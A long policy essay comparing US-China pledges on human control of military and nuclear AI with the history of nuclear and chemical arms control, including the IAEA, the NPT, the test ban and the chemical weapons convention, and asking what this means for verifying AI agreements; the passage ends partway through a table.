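The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision.

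The difference matters in a case like the false alarm of 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. The 2022 wording would keep a person in Petrov's position. Under the Lima wording, either government could have software do his job and pass the alarm straight to a leader with minutes to respond, as long as the leader gave any order to launch.

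### Shenzhen, November 2026

The second understanding, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, concerns military action. Frudd quotes three ways he worded it in a television interview, and they do not mean the same thing.

| Bessent's words ("SI" means AI) | An AI system launches a major attack unprompted | A drone picks its own targets in a battle that a general ordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
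| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Ruled out | Ruled out only if the strike counts as major |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Ruled out | Allowed |

Most of the international argument is about weapons like the drone in the last column. Once someone has activated them, lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Bessent's third wording would allow an army to use thousands of these weapons as long as a person had ordered the operation.

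Nobody seems to have settled which wording applies. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The officials present may help explain this, since the list in 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* includes ministers and advisers for trade, finance and foreign affairs, but no defence minister or senior military officer from either country.

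The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's version, since its phrase about human control does not refer to military operations. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, as NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'* reported. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the idea in October when discussing AI development in general, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The phrase is therefore better read as China's usual wording than as a sign of a new military commitment. On the American side, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that before the trip Bessent had listed keeping human judgment in control among the aims of the AI dialogue.

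The two governments could have published an agreed text. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration", and all three governments released versions that differed mainly in the order of the leaders and countries, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The declaration covered nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. Although it dealt with nuclear war and Russia signed it, it did not extend the Lima pledge to Russia.

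### The votes at the UN

Larger groups had already taken up the nuclear principle. In February 2023 the United States included it in a draft declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the version opened to other governments that November. In September 2024 a military AI summit in Seoul restored the broader 2022 wording in a text that about 60 states endorsed, including the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text. Two months later, it accepted the narrower wording in Lima.

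In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. The United States voted against it and China abstained, a year after the two countries made a similar pledge in Lima.

| General Assembly resolution | For | Against | Abstained | US | Russia | China |
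| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |

Support for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons grew between 2023 and 2025, while the United States went from voting for them to voting against them. The change of president probably explains much of the US shift. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The resolutions had also become more demanding. The 2023 text mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, while the 2025 text looked ahead to negotiations.

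Russia has opposed these resolutions throughout. It argues that existing humanitarian law is enough, and that any discussion belongs in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defines these as systems that nobody can stop once they have started, so the ban would cover few weapons anyone is likely to build.

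In October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, 163 states backed its call to negotiate an instrument.

### The review conference in Geneva

The members of the CCW took up that call in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The convention has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible text on autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Press accounts do not name China among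 the opponents.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection could block an agreement. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026), and the final session ran past four in the morning on 21 November. The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

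The conference ended the day after Bessent's interview. In the same week, the American government called a bilateral understanding on human control a major achievement and, in Geneva, opposed binding rules on the subject.

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the consensus forum. Campaigners and willing governments worked outside it to produce binding treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might stigmatise the weapons and restrain its members, but it would probably leave out the countries best able to build them.

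### Why the pledge was easy and the treaty is not

Biden and Xi gave up very little in Lima. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and the Chinese leadership keeps tight control over its own arsenal. Either side would lose power by handing the decision to a machine, whatever the other did. The agreement had almost no depth, as the bargaining literature uses the term, because both sides would have behaved the same way without it.

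That could change if leaders came to fear an attack so fast that no one would survive to respond. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. According to published accounts, a duty crew remained the last human link, but the system shows why a government might want to automate more of the process. Perimeter may also make Russia more reluctant than China to promise never to do so.

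Autonomous weapons create the opposite incentive. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack alone still works. An army gains from having such drones, and gains more if its enemy has none. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. The command could operate under Bessent's narrowest wording, but perhaps not under a treaty that required human approval for each strike.

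In 1995, the CCW's members agreed to a binding ban on blinding lasers, a weapon the major powers placed little value on. No army had used the lasers widely, and the Pentagon had recently renounced them as a matter of policy. The CCW required consensus then too, so that rule cannot be the whole reason for the deadlock over autonomous weapons. The larger obstacle is that some of the states with a veto want these weapons.

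For the nuclear principle, the difficulty is more likely to be who writes the text and what else it includes. In Lima, two governments chose one sentence and could leave out early warning, disarmament and the other nuclear powers. A General Assembly resolution lets states without nuclear weapons set expectations for those that have them, and they can bring it back every year with stronger language. A government can therefore vote against the resolution and still intend to keep a person in charge of its missiles. Voting against it also has few consequences, since the resolution would not have been binding.

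### Why nobody can check

Neither understanding includes verification. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a machine decides to launch. Checking the nuclear pledge would mean showing a rival the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. An inspector who could confirm that a person must approve a launch might also learn how to block that approval.

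Conventional weapons raise a similar problem. The same drone can fly with or without a human operator, and a software update can switch it between the two modes. Even after an attack, public information often does not show how much a person was involved. A state could record who authorised each strike and show a selection of those records to a rival, but this would reveal details of how it fights.

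The lack of checks matters little for the Lima pledge while neither side wants to break it. It matters more for the Shenzhen understanding, because a commander who believes the enemy has given its weapons full autonomy has a reason to do the same, and the understanding provides no way to show that the belief is wrong.

### Whether such pledges matter

The best precedent for taking such pledges seriously is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the way for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. In January 2022 China, Britain and France joined Russia and the United States in adopting the principle, in a text that Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China,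 EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* reproduced. Each country also said it intended to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use.

Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin soon put his nuclear forces on higher alert. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. When the three leaders repeated the sentence in Shenzhen that November, Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence but added, "We need much more than rhetoric."

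The sentence has coincided with both deep cuts in nuclear weapons and the collapse of the treaties that required those cuts, so it probably caused neither. The treaties of 1987 and 1991 depended on inspections and on a Soviet leader who wanted to reduce military spending. A pledge can still help people argue for restraint. American diplomats can quote the Lima statement to Chinese officials, and an officer in either country can cite it against a proposal to automate launch decisions. The Shenzhen understanding is less useful for this because Chinese officials can say they never agreed to Bessent's wording.

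The United States and China would fix that by publishing one sentence in the same words, and the action plan for "strategic stability" that their leaders ordered in Shenzhen would be a natural place for it. American law could go further without Beijing's consent. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills, one to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military's use of AI and the other to protect the human skills this requires. Congress has not passed either.

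## From the test ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

People who propose international rules for AI borrow more from nuclear diplomacy than from any other field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. Nuclear diplomacy produced binding texts and inspectors to check compliance, both of which the Lima and Shenzhen pledges lack. It took fifteen years and three agreements: the IAEA's founding statute, a partial ban on nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few states drafted each agreement and then offered it to the rest, who had much more influence over some of the texts than others.

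### The IAEA, 1953 to 1957

The first plan for controlling atomic energy began with the most demanding kind of agreement. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the last stage. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and rejected international ownership as a limit on its sovereignty. That December the American delegate forced a vote in a twelve-member UN commission and won ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The first Soviet reactor had started up four days earlier, according to Goldschmidt's *When the IAEA was born* (2006). The commission gave up in 1948, after more than 200 meetings.

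President Dwight Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in December 1953. The nuclear powers would each put some uranium and other nuclear material into a common bank, which would supply other countries for peaceful work. Washington took the idea to Moscow alone, and the two governments exchanged notes for most of 1954. The National Security Archive's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal American account, shows that they were arguing about different things. The Soviets wanted a promise never to use nuclear weapons before they would discuss peaceful uses. They also objected that a reactor that generates electricity produces material for bombs, and later events bore this out. The Americans answered that inspectors could guard against this, and that the United States felt free to go ahead without the Soviet Union.

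The Americans went ahead that summer, first with Britain and Canada, then with France and four uranium producers, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. The United States, Britain and Canada did the drafting. In November 1954 Moscow dropped its precondition, and in October 1955 it accepted the draft as a basis for talks and asked for the agency to have inspectors. The prospect of being left out may have changed Soviet minds, as may a meeting in Geneva in August 1955, where experts from both sides spent a week discussing how to detect diversion.

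The eight governments had planned to collect written comments on their draft and then invite everyone to sign. At the General Assembly in autumn 1955, other governments objected that this gave them too little say. In response, the eight added Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to the group and promised a full conference. The twelve unanimously adopted a revised text in April 1956. Wadsworth (1956), who led the American delegation, reported that the twelve had taken account of written comments from 36 other governments. He also calculated that at least 13 of the 23 members of the agency's governing board could be "counted on" to work with the United States.

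Eighty-one states met in New York that September. Changing any article required a two-thirds majority, or about 55 votes. Delegates voted on some sixty amendments and adopted half of them, but none that the United States opposed, according to the National Security Archive's *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (1956). The American official who wrote the observations recommended the same voting rule for future conferences.

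Inspections were the most contested issue. India argued that they would fall on countries that needed help with nuclear power but not on countries with weapons, which would never have to ask for help. France and Switzerland proposed a compromise under which a country could keep as much of the nuclear material it produced as it needed for research or for reactors it had built or was building, and would hand the rest to the IAEA for safekeeping. The conference accepted this unanimously, and the agency came into being in July 1957.

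The same American official doubted that the agency would have much to inspect, because most countries expected to get nuclear help directly from the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. He thought the general acceptance of controls might prove "somewhat illusory". For several years he was right, but the agency had a staff and a statute by the time the United States and the Soviet Union needed inspectors for a much larger treaty.

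### The test ban of 1963

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. An American test at Bikini atoll in March 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on ending tests began the following year, and the main dispute throughout was over how to verify compliance, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. In 1958 experts from eight countries designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. The three nuclear powers then stopped testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

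An explosion in the air leaves debris that drifts across borders, where another country's aircraft can collect it. A small explosion underground sends out a tremor much like a small earthquake's. American tests showed that the methods for telling the two apart worked less well than experts had believed in 1958. The United States and Britain therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of some unexplained tremors each year. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow three visits a year and regarded any more as spying, while the Americans eventually lowered their demand to seven.

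A misunderstanding made this gap harder to close. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets believed he had offered two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy to accept the lower figure, and Kennedy replied that there had been no such offer. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that by July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three inspections.

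A compromise on five inspections would probably not have settled the matter, because the two sides also disagreed about how large an area each team could search, who could serve on it and which tremors would justify a visit. They reached an agreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The United States and Britain had offered such a draft in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. When Khrushchev changed his mind the next summer, negotiators in Moscow started from that draft and finished the treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to catch a violation.

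The three governments signed on 5 August 1963. More than thirty others signed three days later, and by the time the treaty took effect on 10 October it had 108 signatories. Almost none of the newcomers could have tested a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. France and China, which would have had to forgo atmospheric tests, stayed out. France, which had exploded its first bomb in 1960, tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first in 1964, did so until 1980.

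A ban on underground tests, which the treaty had left out, proved very hard to add. Underground testing increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and each of the three founders could veto amendments. In 1988 six states, led by Mexico and Indonesia, used the treaty's amendment procedure to propose extending the ban to underground tests. The members met to consider the proposal in January 1991, and the United States made clear it would block any change. By then the technical objection had weakened, since the two superpowers had jointly measured each other's underground explosions in 1988. A separate treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

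### A treaty with a blank article

The test ban did not stop a country from building a bomb or receiving one from an ally. In December 1962 US Secretary of State Dean Rusk began sounding out Britain, France and West Germany about a ban on passing nuclear weapons to others. The Soviet Union was unenthusiastic at first because NATO was considering a shared nuclear fleet that might give West Germany some control over the weapons. Once the United States dropped that plan in 1966, Washington and Moscow could agree on the main prohibitions.

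By the end of June 1967 Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had finished a text without a clause on verification. The Press' *Nuclear Treaty* (1967) reported that other governments would discuss the remaining points while the two kept working on the missing clause. On 24 August the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. Both drafts left Article III blank. It was reserved for safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

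Both superpowers wanted inspections of countries without nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about who should carry them out. The six members of Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, already had a common inspection system and wanted to keep it. The Soviets saw this as America's allies inspecting themselves. West German companies also worried that foreign inspectors would take industrial secrets. The two delegations decided to leave the inspection article blank for the committee to discuss, according to NonPro Archive's *Page 96 from rg 0383 ud-wx-1343-q container 2* (2023), which summarises an American document. In the same round of talks, the United States accepted Soviet wording on an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

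The two sides filled in the article by January 1968. It let a state make its safeguards agreement with the IAEA either individually or together with other states, so the Euratom countries could sign as a group. In December 1967 the United States and Britain had offered to open their own civil plants to IAEA inspectors. The treaty did not require this, but the offer addressed the complaint that only the two countries' commercial competitors would have to admit inspectors.

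### What other states obtained

Countries such as West Germany, Japan, Italy, Sweden and India could have built nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been worth much less without them. This gave them more leverage than most signatories of the test ban had. A history declassified by the U.S. Department of State (2018) lists amendments or comments from Brazil, Britain, Burma, India and Italy. Other governments proposed their own, and the draft changed considerably in ten months.

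| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Treaty of July 1968 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Blank | States without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
| Peaceful use | A right to develop nuclear energy and take part in exchanges of information | The same right, and a duty on states able to help others to do so |
| Disarmament | An aim in the preamble | A binding duty to negotiate in good faith |
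| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision by majority on how long to extend it |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks |

Mexico pressed for a duty to negotiate disarmament and for more help with civil nuclear technology. Italy did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while others might acquire them. India wanted protection against China and firmer commitments to disarm, but it found neither credible in the form offered and never signed. The General Assembly endorsed the final text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

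The concession on disarmament had no deadline and no inspectors, so states without the bomb could do little if negotiations stalled. The treaty's limited duration gave them some bargaining power. In 1995 the nuclear powers needed a majority of members to extend the treaty, so they promised to finish negotiating a full test ban by the following year and backed a resolution on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In return, the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which meant that the states without the bomb could not use the same leverage again. The Middle East zone has not been established.

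### What safeguards measure

Inspectors treat nuclear material much as auditors treat money. Every plant declares its stock and records what comes in and goes out. At intervals the inspectors compare the records with what they find when they weigh, count and sample the material themselves. They then work out how much is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − shipments − closing stock

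Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 45 and has 103 left. It should have 105, so 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap may be due to theft, or to material stuck in pipes and small measurement errors. The IAEA judges such a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

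Measurement alone is not precise enough at a very large plant. A factory that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year extracts around 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-proof seals, and they visit often enough to notice a loss before anyone could turn the material into a weapon.

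### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

This accounting begins with what a state has declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had been done in other buildings at Tuwaitha. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also planned to use the inspected fuel to make a bomb before inspectors returned.

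The IAEA already had the legal right to request special inspections, but it had never used it to look for undeclared sites and had little information about where they might be. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, a state describes its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which may show that somebody enriched uranium there.

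The protocol binds only states that accept it. More than 140 have done so, but as of 2025 others, including Brazil and Egypt, had not. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in 2021. Tightening a treaty with nearly universal membership therefore required each government's separate consent, and the states that caused most concern could refuse.

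### Who joined, who refused and who left

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China and France qualified but refused to join until 1992. China had long attacked the treaty as a superpower monopoly, and France said it would behave as if it were a member. They gained full recognition as nuclear powers when they joined, so their 24 years outside did them little harm. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

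North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Under the treaty, a member that withdraws must give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and left in 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006. It had obtained nuclear technology as a member and then left, and the other members have never agreed on a penalty for doing so.

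Even so, nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. The treaty deserves part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. American protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to want their own weapons, and Washington put direct pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret weapons work. The treaty made such pressure easier to justify, and inspections made cheating slower and riskier.

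### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members held their eleventh review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and again failed to agree on a final document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) points out that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The last agreed document dates from 2010.

The immediate obstacle to consensus was apparently Iran's nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to the programme that the United States insisted on keeping. By the last day, the draft's only statement on Iran was that it must never develop nuclear weapons, and this was in brackets. Negotiators had also removed every mention of North Korea's programme and a direct call on the United States and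 Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Analysts disagree about how much the dispute over Iran explains the failure of the 11th review conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that single regional disputes also blocked the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and thinks review conferences should not focus on them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. Removing Iran from the agenda would have dealt with only one of these problems. The 1968 promise to negotiate on disarmament is still the main source of grievance for states that agreed not to build the bomb, and they have had fewer ways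 to press the nuclear powers on it since the treaty was extended in 1995.

The 2026 review conference's failure to agree on a final document didn't change any member's legal duties, since such a document only reviews the treaty. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, still called the failure "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026) found the members still divided on disarmament, on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and on peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

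### How far the analogy carries to AI

Enemies can write rules for the rest of the world while competing with each other. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. These examples should count against the claim that the United States and China must become friendlier before they can agree on anything about AI.

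Non-proliferation was unusually easy for the superpowers to agree on, though. They already had the weapons, and every new nuclear state would have reduced their advantage and added to their risks. Under the treaty, they kept their arsenals while non-nuclear members agreed not to acquire any. The United States and China are still trying to get ahead of each other in AI, and companies in both countries publish models that anyone can download. The two countries do not share a finished capability that they want to deny to everyone else. Their shared interest is narrower, perhaps limited to keeping criminals and terrorists away from systems that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

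Material accounting also works because taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves 8 kilograms less in it. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. Making fissile material takes large, specialised plants, while a copied model can run on hardware in ordinary commercial use.

Chips are a better equivalent, since factories make them in known numbers and nobody can copy them. But nobody has kept records of them so far, and Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is too uncertain to audit. A chip's significance also changes, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, while a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1968.

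The test ban suggests that one way around the problem is to begin with what each side can already see. A government can test any model that a rival's companies release to the public, but not one they use only internally. An agreement on released models alone would be quick to write and need no inspectors, but developers might respond as the nuclear powers did in 1963 and do more of the dangerous work where nobody can observe it.

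Private ownership makes an agreement harder to carry out, though less so than it first appears. In 1963 three governments could stop tests by giving orders to their own weapons programmes, whereas Washington and Beijing would each need domestic law or some other means of controlling companies. But IAEA inspectors have worked in privately owned plants for decades, and negotiators in 1967 faced the same worry about trade secrets that AI companies raise now. They addressed it by limiting what inspectors could see and by accepting inspections of American and British civil plants.

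A more serious difference is the time available for negotiation. Five and a half years passed between Rusk's first approach to the allies and the signing of the treaty, and another 29 before the Additional Protocol. The delay was tolerable because building a bomb took most countries many years. A comparable delay in AI would span several generations of models.

The exemption for its founders is the part of the nuclear bargain that would transfer worst to AI. The treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but does not subject the nuclear powers' arsenals to inspection. An AI treaty modeled on it would send inspectors to countries with few advanced laboratories and exempt the two that have most of the world's AI computing capacity. Other governments would have good reason to refuse, and the inspections would miss most of the risk. The American and British offers of December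 1967 are a more useful precedent, because the states writing the rules volunteered some of their own plants for inspection. For AI, the founders would have to open their leading laboratories to inspection from the start.

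## Chemical weapons: a US–Soviet deal made to speed a global treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, requires every member to give up chemical weapons and, unlike the nuclear treaty, does not exempt its founders. Inspectors visit American and Russian plants on the same terms as plants anywhere else. To speed up negotiations on the convention, the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements of their own, in September 1989 and June 1990. These are arms control's closest precedent for a US–China deal on AI meant to lead to a global one, although Washington and Moscow carried out much of what they had promised late or not at all.

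### Geneva in the 1980s

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture or storage, and more than 40 states joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. Talks on a complete ban began in 1968 in the body that became the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had 39 members by 1992 and made decisions by consensus. Inspection was the main obstacle. A nerve-agent factory looks like any other chemical plant from the outside, so satellites could not verify a ban, and the Soviet Union insisted that states be free to refuse inspectors.

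From 1984 the delegates worked on a shared draft, the "rolling text", which helped to lock in what they had agreed, according to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). That April the United States proposed inspections of government sites at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. In 1986 Britain suggested a compromise that let a state keep inspectors out of a building if it offered an alternative, such as samples from the surrounding area. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections without a right of refusal, and Moscow soon went beyond the British compromise and accepted the American version. Bernauer attributes the change mainly to reform inside the Soviet bloc. The breakthrough on inspection came two years before the first bilateral agreement.

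Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians made a ban more urgent, and 149 states backed one at a conference in Paris in January 1989. But delegates in Geneva made little progress that year on the hardest questions, including how to conduct inspections on demand and in what order countries should destroy their stocks.

### The Wyoming memorandum

Shevardnadze and the American secretary of state, James Baker, signed a memorandum at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989. In the first phase, each side would declare the amounts, types and locations of its chemical agents, then show the other some of its weapons sites and two civilian chemical plants. The second phase called for detailed inventories and real inspections.

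The two countries exchanged the first declarations on 29 December. According to *Arms Control* (1994), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, the Soviet Union declared a stock of 40,000 tonnes in seven places, and the United States held about 31,000 tonnes in nine. Western estimates of the Soviet stock had run as high as 700,000 tonnes. Each side could temporarily withhold the location of up to 2 per cent of its weapons, because Washington did not want to give details of those it kept in West Germany.

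The host chose the sites for the first visits, so the visits could not have exposed a hidden stockpile. Each side's experts saw how the other stored and made its weapons, and the hosts got practice in receiving foreign officials. The visits ended in February 1991, according to *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), an American fact sheet.

The second phase would have been a harder test. The memorandum allowed each side up to ten inspections before negotiators initialled the global treaty and five more while legislatures considered it. Each side made only five, in 1994: two routine visits, one trial of an inspection on demand and two inspections on demand. By then the convention had been open for signature for more than a year, so the lessons came too late to change its text, though they could still help the officials preparing to run it.

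Countries held trial inspections on their own territory early enough to influence the drafting of the treaty. The records of the Conference on Disarmament describe one in West Germany on 9 February 1989, at a plant that made a chemical on the draft treaty's lists. It tested whether the draft gave inspectors workable criteria for deciding that a civilian plant was not making weapons. Many other countries ran similar trials, and the delegates in Geneva reviewed the results.

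### The destruction agreement of June 1990

On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks without waiting for the global treaty. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1990) required each side to begin destroying its stock by the end of 1992, destroy half of it by the end of 1999 and hold no more than 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002. Each side would keep inspectors permanently at the other's destruction plants.

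Once the global treaty was in force, the United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their stocks to 500 tonnes within eight years. A conference of treaty members would then decide whether enough countries had joined to justify destroying the rest. To proceed, a majority had to vote in favour, including every state present that had publicly declared a stockpile by the end of 1991 and joined the treaty early. At the start of the 1990s, only these two countries had publicly declared one, so either could probably have vetoed the decision and kept its last 500 tonnes.

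Washington argued that the superpowers should keep a reserve of chemical weapons, because other states would have less reason to join the treaty if the superpowers had already destroyed all of theirs. Most delegations in Geneva had criticised an earlier version of this idea. They feared that a reserve would give other states a reason to stay out, and that nobody could agree on which countries could make chemical weapons.

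The 1990 agreement never entered into force. The two sides did not finish the inspection procedures they had promised by the end of that year. According to GAO, they disagreed about the number of inspections, how to carry them out and how Russia could convert old weapons plants to civilian use. Russia also lacked the money and technology to destroy its weapons, and local opposition had kept its only destruction plant, at Chapayevsk, from opening. In 1996 the Russian prime minister told Washington that the bilateral agreements had outlived their usefulness. Russia's first working destruction plant opened in December 2002, when the agreement would have limited its stock to 5,000 tonnes.

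*US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction* (Khripunov and Parshall, 1999) describes mutual suspicion and Russian reluctance to be open, even though neither country still made chemical weapons and both considered them militarily irrelevant.

### What went into the convention

Much of the final text came from other governments, or from changes of position that neither bilateral agreement required.

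| Part of the convention | Where it came from | How it ended up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destruction of all stocks | The Geneva draft, with US–Soviet proposals on the pace | Ten years, with no reserve for the superpowers |
| Destruction of weapons plants | A joint US–Soviet proposal of 1988 | Conversion to civilian use allowed in exceptional cases |
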